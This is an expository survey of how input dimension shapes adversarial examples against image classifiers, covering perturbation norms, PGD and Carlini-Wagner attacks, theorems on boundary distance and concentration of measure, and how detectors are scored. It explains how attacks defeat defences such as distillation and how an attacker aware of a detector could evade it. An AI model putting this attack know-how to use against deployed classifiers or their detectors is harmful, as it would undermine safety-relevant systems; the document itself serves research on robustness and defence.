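# How Input Dimensionality Affects Adversarial Examples and Their Detection

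## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the meanings of dimension

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, by a small amount, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually an image. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, and a network that had classified the image correctly now assigns it to another class. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of how data affect such attacks, gives the example of a stop sign that a driving system classifies as a speed limit. Researchers also call these evasion attacks, to distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

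A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters a neural network as 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528. Researchers have long suspected that having so many inputs helps make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, if only because an attacker who can change many values needs to change each one very little. This raises the questions of how far an attacker must move an input to change the model's answer, in which directions, and whether a defender can detect the move. The answers depend a good deal on how distance is measured and how dimension is defined.

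### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of n numbers, and returns one class from a fixed set. A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the returned class changes. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the set of inputs where classes tie for the highest probability. When n = 2, the boundary is typically a curve in the plane, and in general it is a surface of n − 1 dimensions. The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that moves it across the boundary.

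*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes three definitions of an adversarial example in current use. Under the simplest, an altered input is adversarial if the classifier's prediction changes. Under the second, the new prediction must differ from the true class of the altered input, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Under the third, the new prediction must differ from the true class of the original input. The three definitions nearly coincide if the classifier is usually right and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. The distinction matters mostly for theorems, because some cover perfect classifiers and others do not.

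An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class chosen in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an untargeted attack amounts to trying every wrong class as a target and keeping the result closest to the original input. The shortest targeted change is therefore at least as long as the shortest untargeted one, though it may be only a little longer.

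### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the list of changes that the attacker makes to the n inputs. Its Euclidean (L2) norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its maximum (L∞) norm is the size of the largest single change. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm divided by n, or the average squared change per input.

A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose each number moves up or down by 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This change has a maximum norm of 0.01, a Euclidean norm of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, and an MSE of 0.0001. The table compares it with two variations.

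| Perturbation | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on each of 3,072 inputs | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.0001 |
| 0.55 on a single one of 3,072 inputs | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 on each of 150,528 inputs | 0.01 | 3.88 | 0.0001 |

The middle row puts the whole change into one number, which would probably show up as an odd-coloured dot, but the Euclidean norm and the MSE stay the same. The last row applies the original faint change to a 224 by 224 image, and the Euclidean length grows sevenfold while the other two measures stay the same. Someone using Euclidean length could therefore correctly report that the attack needs a longer perturbation on the larger image, while someone using either of the other measures could correctly report no extra distortion. Conversely, if the Euclidean distance to the boundary stayed at 0.55 while the image grew from 3,072 to 150,528 inputs,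 the MSE needed to cross the boundary would fall by a factor of 49.

A perturbation can also be measured relative to the size of the data. An image whose pixel values are all 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 27.7 with 3,072 inputs and about 194 with 150,528, and the 0.01 perturbation is 2% of either length. As image resolution rises, relative distance and MSE move together because the length of the image also grows with the square root of n. The two measures can differ greatly when the extra inputs carry no data.

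### Input dimension, intrinsic dimension and codimension

Each point on a circle of radius 1, drawn on a sheet of paper, has two coordinates, so the input dimension n, which many authors call the ambient dimension, is 2. But one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary, is 1. The codimension, n − d, is also 1, because at any point only one independent direction leads off the circle, inwards or outwards.

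Writing 98 zeros after the two coordinates of every point places the same circle in a space of 100 dimensions. The circle is unchanged and d is still 1, but n is now 100 and the codimension is 99. One of the 99 directions off the circle is the original one, towards or away from the centre. The other 98 lead out of the plane, into regions with no data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, built a test set on this pattern, with codimensions up to 500. They used two circles with the same centre, of radius 1 and radius 3, one for each class. Together the circles form the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on which the data lie. The best boundary between the classes runs halfway between the circles, at a Euclidean distance of 1 from each. Adding zeros to the coordinates changes neither this distance nor its ratio to the size of the circles. However,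 the MSE of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary falls from 1/2 in the plane to 1/100 in 100 dimensions. Anyone who looked at the MSE alone would conclude that the classes had become fifty times easier to confuse, although the data and the ideal boundary have not moved. A trained network may learn a worse boundary than the ideal one.

The intrinsic dimension d of a set of photographs can't be measured directly, so researchers have to estimate it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) does this using the distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a small radius r of a given point grows roughly as rᵈ, so d can be estimated from the distances to that point's nearest neighbours. If T₁, …, Tₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in increasing order, the local estimate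 is one divided by the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over the k − 1 closer neighbours. The paper then combines the local estimates across the data set.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Pope and colleagues obtained estimates from 13 to 26 for k between 3 and 20, so the result depends considerably on k. For ImageNet, a much larger collection whose images each have 150,528 inputs, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43. As a check, they ran the method on artificial images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. These results do not prove that natural images lie on a smooth manifold, an idea that they themselves call controversial. But the uncertainty in the estimates hardly matters for codimension, because even the highest one leaves CIFAR-10 images with more than 3,000 independent directions that lead off the data.

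### What an attack computes

Most experiments on this subject use one of two attacks, both of which assume that the attacker can see inside the network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a set of permitted changes, for instance all those with a maximum norm below some budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss, its measure of error, with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the n numbers would increase the error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction. If the step leaves the permitted set, the attacker moves the input back to the nearest permitted point (the projection). The attacker then repeats the procedure. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does the same with a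 single step.

Used this way, PGD shows whether the attacker fooled the network within a given budget. It can also estimate distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made the budget so large that the projection had no effect, and stopped the search as soon as the network made a mistake. In training they allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1,000, although two colour images of 400 by 400 pixels can differ by at most 693.

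The Carlini-Wagner or CW attack looks for a short perturbation from the outset. In its Euclidean version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. The function f measures how far the logit of the target class lags behind the highest of the others, and it is zero once the target has caught up. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, since staying close to the original is worth more than crossing the boundary. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a longer perturbation than it needed. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. When they compared versions of f, they gave this search 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. A successful run should end just across the boundary.

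Neither method is certain to find the nearest crossing. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. If a perturbation of length 0.5 fools the network, the true distance is at most 0.5, but it could be 0.3. The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on such networks, so the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed. A lower bound requires a proof that no shorter perturbation works, which is much harder to obtain.

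If the measured distance falls as the number of inputs, n, rises, the boundary may have come closer or the search may have become more efficient on larger inputs, and the measurement alone does not show which. A distance that rises with n is also ambiguous, because a search in more dimensions may need more steps than the experimenter allowed.

### Scoring a detector

One defence is to train the network on adversarial examples until it resists them, but this lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and standard models, found that the ten most robust models on each benchmark were between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the median standard model. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to catch the attack. It gives each input a score, higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags the input when the score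 passes a threshold. The score may come from the image, from the network's internal activity or, in a counter-attack, from the length of a second perturbation that the defender computes.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags. A defender rarely knows what attacks to expect, so *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold from clean images alone, at the score that only a tolerable share of a clean sample, say 2%, exceeds. A threshold that allows fewer false positives also misses more attacks. One detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) caught 95.42% of FGSM attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, 86.79% at 5%, and 57.67% at 1%.

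Researchers who want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the AUROC for this purpose in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, and warned that it is less suitable when attacks are much rarer than clean inputs.

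Suppose attackers alter 100 inputs in a million. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch at most 100 attacks, yet its AUROC could still be high. For this reason, some recent work reports results at very low false positive rates. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks on an image classifier, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images. However, those attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a perturbation that fools both.

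## How adding inputs changes the distance to the decision boundary

An attack on a neural network gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives this distance and shows when adding inputs would reduce it.

### The distance formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score, g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. It returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The absolute value of the score is the margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x).

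If the attacker's budget is a Euclidean length, the best direction is that of w itself, and each unit of length changes the score by ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean norm of the weights. If instead every input may move by up to ε, the attacker moves each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In both cases

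boundary distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖*,

where the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest change in score that a perturbation of length 1 can produce. The dual norm is ‖w‖₂ for Euclidean distance and ‖w‖₁ for maximum-norm distance. With two inputs, weights of 3 and 4 and a margin of 10, the Euclidean distance is 10/5 = 2 and the maximum-norm distance is 10/7, or about 1.43.

Doubling the bias b and all the weights doubles the margin but doesn't move the boundary. The change in distance to the boundary as the number of inputs n rises therefore depends on how fast the margin grows compared with the norm of the weights, and researchers have disagreed about this.

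### Do small changes add up?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that high dimension makes even linear classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples, which researchers had tended to blame on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier ought to ignore changes of that size. But if the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who moves all n inputs by ε can shift the score by εmn. With ε and m both equal to 0.01, the shift is 0.31 for 3,072 inputs and 15 for 150,528. The second shift is 49 times larger because there are 49 times as many inputs, each changed by the same amount.

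Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear method, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate to 99%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, w·x rises in proportion to n just as w·δ does, so their ratio doesn't change. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, with a little added noise, and training one linear classifier on the original digits and another on the enlarged ones. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to misclassify 99%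 of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31. That 6.7-fold increase is close to the square root of the 51-fold increase in pixels, which is about 7.1, so the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16 and the perturbations looked no fainter on the larger images.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half of a 100 by 100 image is random noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half almost no weight, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary. A person would also place that image between the two classes.

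Both sides use sound algebra but disagree about how w·x grows with the number of inputs, n. If most pixels push the score towards the correct class, their contributions add up in proportion to n. If the contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of n. The attacker's contributions grow in proportion to n in either case, because the attacker chooses their signs. So the effect of extra inputs depends on what they contain and on the weights the classifier gives them.

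### Three ways of adding inputs

If a classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and a data point has a margin of 1, then ‖w‖₂ is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 10. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is therefore 1, and the maximum-norm distance is 0.1. The shortest Euclidean perturbation has an MSE of 0.01.

Suppose each input appears k times and the classifier divides the original weight equally among the copies. The score and ‖w‖₁ stay the same, but ‖w‖₂ falls by a factor of √k. The Euclidean distance therefore grows by a factor of √k, while the maximum-norm distance and the MSE stay fixed. This is essentially what Tanay and Griffin did when they enlarged the digits. The result depends on the weight being divided equally. A classifier could also give one copy a weight of 100 and another a weight of −100, which cancel on all real data because the copies are always equal. An attacker can change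 the copies separately, so a tiny change would be enough to cross the boundary.

**Irrelevant inputs.** Suppose instead that the new inputs are zero for all real data, like the zeros added to the coordinates of the circles. If their weights are also zero, the boundary distance stays at 1 however many there are. Now give each one a stray weight of 0.05, which gradient descent without a penalty on weights would never remove, since an input that is always zero has no effect on the training loss. After k additions the Euclidean distance is

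1 / √(1 + 0.05²k),

which is 0.71 for 400 extra inputs and 0.2 for 9,600. The classifier's answers on real data are exactly the same throughout. With 9,600 extra inputs, 96% of the squared length of the shortest perturbation lies in inputs that carry no information.

**Weakly informative inputs.** In the last case, each input has a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One such input is almost useless, but the sum of n of them has a mean of ±0.1n and a standard deviation of only √n. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is correct with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.1√n, which is 84% for 100 inputs and 99.9% for 1,000. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.2 can reverse the sign of each mean, which reduces accuracy to 16% with 100 inputs and 0.08% with 1,000. Adding inputs therefore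 improves accuracy on clean data while making the classifier more vulnerable to attack.

The budget of 0.2 matters here because whether robustness improves or worsens with n can depend entirely on the budget the experimenter picks. If the attacker can shift each input by only 0.05, accuracy under attack rises from 69% with 100 inputs to 94% with 1,000. The average maximum-norm distance to the boundary is 0.1 at every n, but as n grows, the noise averages out and the distances of individual data points cluster more tightly around 0.1. An attack then succeeds on nearly all of the points if its budget is above 0.1 and on very few if it is below.

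The table shows each way of going from 100 inputs to 1,000, with averages for the weakly informative case.

| Inputs | Euclidean distance | Maximum-norm distance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ten copies of each | 3.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 900 zeros with stray weights of 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 900 more weakly informative inputs | 3.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Only the stray weights bring the boundary closer. The MSE falls 32-fold, but this exaggerates the change, as it did for the circles, because a factor of 10 comes from the larger n. The Euclidean distance and the distance relative to the size of the data both fall by 45%.

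Real inputs are usually a mixture of these types. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studied systems that detect network intrusions. Attack success against several models fell as the number of features rose from 12 to 30, then climbed steeply as the number of features rose to 123.

### Random directions and the worst direction

The formula assumes that the attacker knows the weights. If the input moves in a random direction instead, reaching the boundary typically takes a step about √n times longer than the best one, or 55 times longer for 3,072 inputs and 388 times for 150,528. This is because a direction of length 1 has n perpendicular components whose squares add up to 1, so on average the square of any one of them is 1/n. The component along w is therefore typically about 1/√n, and the rest of the movement runs parallel to the boundary.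 Half of all random directions need a step more than about 1.5 times these lengths.

If a 32 by 32 colour image lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary, a step in a random direction must typically have a length of about 28 to reach the boundary, which is the Euclidean length of a uniform mid-grey image. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail after a change too small to see. In a linear example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the adversarial distance stayed at 0.1 for every number of inputs n, while the amount of random noise that the classifier withstood grew with n and was at least 15 times the adversarial distance at n = 2,500.

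Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyzed the case between these extremes, where the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The perturbation must then be about √(n/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. With a random subspace of 1% of the dimensions, the attacker can therefore find a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one. The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small. For a subspace of 1% of the dimensions, a ball with a radius of roughly 500 boundary distances must fit against the boundary on each side. In their experiments, the formula was very accurate for the deep image networks of the time.

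The gap also explains why training on noisy images does little to protect against attacks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of digits after an FGSM attack. Training on images with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by the same amount as in the attack reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

### Gradients in neural networks

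Near a given input, the gradient of a network's loss with respect to that input has the same role as the weights of a linear classifier. If the perturbation is small enough, the loss rises by at most ε times the dual norm of this gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used this bound in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to study how vulnerability depends on n when the permitted change per pixel stays fixed.

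The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a correction for how a neuron's weights are usually set. Before training, programmers usually choose the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, n, so that the output has about the same size at any n. The average size of the weights, m, then shrinks like 1/√n. An attacker who changes each input by ε can therefore shift the output by an amount, εmn, that grows with √n instead of n. For a single linear neuron whose inputs have an average square of 1, the typical output is about 1 at any n, but changing every input by 0.01 can shift it by about 0.44 when n is 3,072 and by about 3.1 when n is 150,528. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is about 1 in both cases, but relative to the length of the input it is about seven times smaller at the larger n.

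Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds at the start of training for a broad class of deep networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They assumed that each unit is off half the time, independently of the weights. They also assumed that the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and that they are uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers. The gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When these contributions are squared and averaged, the factors of 2 cancel against the chance that a unit is off, and the number of paths cancels against the variances. The average squared gradient is therefore 1/n for each pixel, whatever the number or size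 of the layers. The theorem covers fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks, but not those with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers.

None of these assumptions holds after training, so the researchers tested the theory experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The input dimension n is 64 times larger for the largest images than for the smallest, so the theory predicts an eightfold increase in the sum of the absolute gradient components. On test images, this sum grew in proportion to √n, and PGD attacks with a fixed maximum norm succeeded more often on the larger images. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size.

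This is surprising because the larger images contain only copies of the original pixels. A linear classifier that divided each weight equally among the copies would have kept the same maximum-norm distance. The trained networks evidently responded to differences between neighbouring copies, which are always identical in the data, instead of averaging them. Their extra sensitivity resembles that caused by the stray weights on irrelevant inputs.

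Training can reduce or even remove this growth. A defender can add a penalty on the size of the gradient to the training loss, which for small perturbations is equivalent to training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on PGD examples, and as they made this training stronger, the dependence on n weakened and eventually vanished. Accuracy hardly fell at first, but it began to drop at about the strength where the dependence had nearly gone. For a given accuracy, PGD training gave about the same vulnerability at every image size, as if the images had first been shrunk back to 32 by 32 pixels. When they repeated the experiment with real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and reduced versions of them, PGD training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness at full resolution, so the additional detail seems to have helped the defence.

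On the training images, the gradients became independent of n even without a penalty, but on the test images they kept growing with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, a network tends to return to the large gradients it started with.

### Theorems about random networks

Large gradients alone do not prove that the boundary is near, since the margin may also be large and the gradient may change before the attacker reaches it. A series of theorems addresses both problems for untrained networks with random initial weights. Each network has one output, whose sign gives the class.

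*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) explains why a small step can cross the decision boundary of a random two-layer network. When the input has n dimensions and is scaled to a Euclidean length of √n, the output is a sum of many random terms that mostly cancel. The size of the output and the length of the gradient therefore both stay roughly constant as n grows. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n, so the network is almost linear over those distances, and one step of roughly constant length along the gradient flips the output's sign. Relative to the input, the step has a length of about 1/√n, which is 1.8% for 3,072 inputs and 0.26% for 150,528, up to a constant factor.

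Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the earliest of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*. They found the same relative distance, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists, so the vulnerability comes from the network, not the data. Bubeck and colleagues removed the narrowing condition for most two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then covered any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the upper limit on width and allowed many units other than ReLU.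 They did this by proving that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, which is the only direction the attacker uses, instead of throughout a neighbourhood.

Bartlett and colleagues showed that if the number of layers grows fast enough with n, a random ReLU network computes almost the same output for every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it also can't classify inputs.

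All these results are upper bounds on the distance. A lower bound follows from the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change anywhere, because no perturbation shorter than the size of the output divided by this constant can flip the output's sign. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) determines the constant up to a fixed factor for very wide random ReLU networks without bias terms, for every norm from L1 to L∞. It follows that the Euclidean boundary distance of a typical input of length √n neither shrinks nor grows with n and depends only very weakly on the number of layers, while the maximum-norm distance falls like 1/√n.

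### From random to trained networks

Training changes both the margin and the gradient, and none of the theorems about random networks shows which changes more. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image. This agrees with the theory, but they used only one input dimension n, so the experiment does not test how the distance scales with n.

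Proofs about trained networks cover special cases. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identified settings where gradient training leads a two-layer ReLU network to a vulnerable solution although robust ones exist. In these settings, a single perturbation works for every training example. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) describes a case where fooling a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point requires a perturbation of order √n, while a much smaller one fools a trained network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and colleagues that networks remain vulnerable under lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. The weights of networks in practical use generally move further.

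There is also evidence that trained networks are not linear near their inputs. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more changes of piece along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation, but it refutes only the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. The theorems about random networks require only that the gradient stays nearly the same from piece to piece, which a count of pieces does not measure.

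Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary more directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and on a normally trained network even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten classes would have run out of such directions after nine, because any further perpendicular change would not alter the ranking of the classes. The boundary around an image must therefore bend, so a linear approximation can describe the nearest crossing but not the whole neighbourhood.

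Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, and that the training method mattered much more than the architecture. They did not vary n, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied it and found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as n rises. They leave open whether this is mainly due to network architecture or to how data are distributed in high-dimensional spaces.

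## Theorems on when high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The theorems about random networks each cover one kind of classifier, but other theorems cover every classifier, regardless of how it was built or trained. They combine a fact about the geometry of high-dimensional space with an assumption about the data, and imply that for any classifier, most inputs are close to one it misclassifies. Nobody disputes the geometry, but the assumption about the data is open to dispute.

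### Concentration of measure

An image with n inputs, each between 0 and 1, is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. A point chosen uniformly at random from the cube looks like television static. Let A be the half of the cube where the inputs add up to less than n/2. The sum for a random image typically differs from n/2 by about √(n/12). An attacker can change the sum by that amount by spreading the change evenly over all n inputs, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(n/12)/√n, or about 0.29. A typical image outside A is therefore about 0.29 from A for every n, while two random images are about √(n/6) apart, which is 23 for 3,072 inputs and 158 for 150,528.

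Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial probability, whatever the shape of the set. The concentration function gives the exact relationship. If μ(A) is the probability of a set A, and A_ε is the set of all points within distance ε of A, then

α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) among all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

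In other words, α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than ε away from a set that holds at least half of it. For the uniform distribution on the unit cube, α(ε) is at most e^(−πε²) for every n, which is 4.3% at ε = 1 and 0.0003% at ε = 2. On a sphere of radius 1, it is at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2), which falls as n rises. The two results differ mainly in scale, because the diagonal of the cube grows like √n while the diameter of the sphere is always 2.

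### From concentration to adversarial examples

The argument needs one premise about the space, one about the classifier and one about the data. The space must be concentrated. The classifier must assign at most half of the space to the class in question, which is true of every class except possibly one. The rest of the space then fills at least half of the total, so all but a share α(ε) of the space lies within ε of it. An attacker can't push the remaining points out of the class's region with a perturbation of length ε.

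The premise about the data is that the class's probability density is nowhere more than U times that of the uniform distribution, which limits how much the class can be concentrated on these safe points. A random member of the class is then safe with probability at most U · α(ε). Otherwise, the classifier already gets it wrong or it has an adversarial example within ε.

This holds regardless of the boundary's shape or how the classifier was trained. But the conclusion is alarming only if ε is small compared with the distances between ordinary inputs and U is not large enough to cancel α(ε).

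### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset whose distribution they knew exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

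They then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returns the point to the same sphere after every step, so the altered point keeps its true class and stays on the data manifold. The attack found errors close to randomly chosen points. On the inner sphere, the mean Euclidean distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

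Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier has an accuracy of p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof uses the fact that, among sets of errors of a given size, the one furthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere above a certain height. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small patch around the pole that starts at a height of 0.98. But in n dimensions the height of a random point is typically only about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie near the equator. With n = 500, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of about 0.10, which is close to most points.

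Improving accuracy therefore raises the limit on the distance to the nearest error very little. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data, and the distance was always close to the limit for the network's error rate.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a perfect classifier exists for this problem, such as one whose boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15. A simpler network built from squaring units learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. Trained on a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but it still had adversarial examples. This can happen in high dimensions because errors too rare to appear in testing can still lie near almost every point. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their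 first experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though it may have missed some.

### The unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to perfect classifiers and to the unit cube, where images actually lie. Take a class whose density never exceeds U, and a classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to it. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of ε, with a probability of at least

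1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.

For a class spread uniformly over the cube, U is 1. At ε = 1 the subtracted term is e^(−π)/(2π), or about 0.007, so the theorem covers 99.3% of the class. For this class, the formula does not depend on the number of inputs n, so the guaranteed absolute distance stays the same as n grows, but it shrinks relative to the distance between images. A distance of 1 is 4.4% of the typical distance between two random images with 3,072 inputs, and 0.6% with 150,528. The distortion per input, measured as MSE, falls from 0.0003 to 0.000007.

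The theorem is not very informative for the maximum norm. The same formula holds, but a maximum-norm distance of 1 allows the attacker to turn every black pixel white. A tighter proof would not help much, because a classifier could look only at whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, and the attacker would then have to change that pixel by 0.25 on average, however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets of images defined this way nearly match their bound.

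They also list ways around the theorem. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can leave most of the cube without a class, as a detector in effect does. An attacker could still cause trouble by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region. Adversarial examples may also be too hard to compute in practice, since the theorem only proves that they exist.

### Starting from errors

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes that the data distribution is concentrated and that the classifier makes some errors, instead of limiting the class's density and the size of its region. The second assumption is needed because the paper uses the definition under which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

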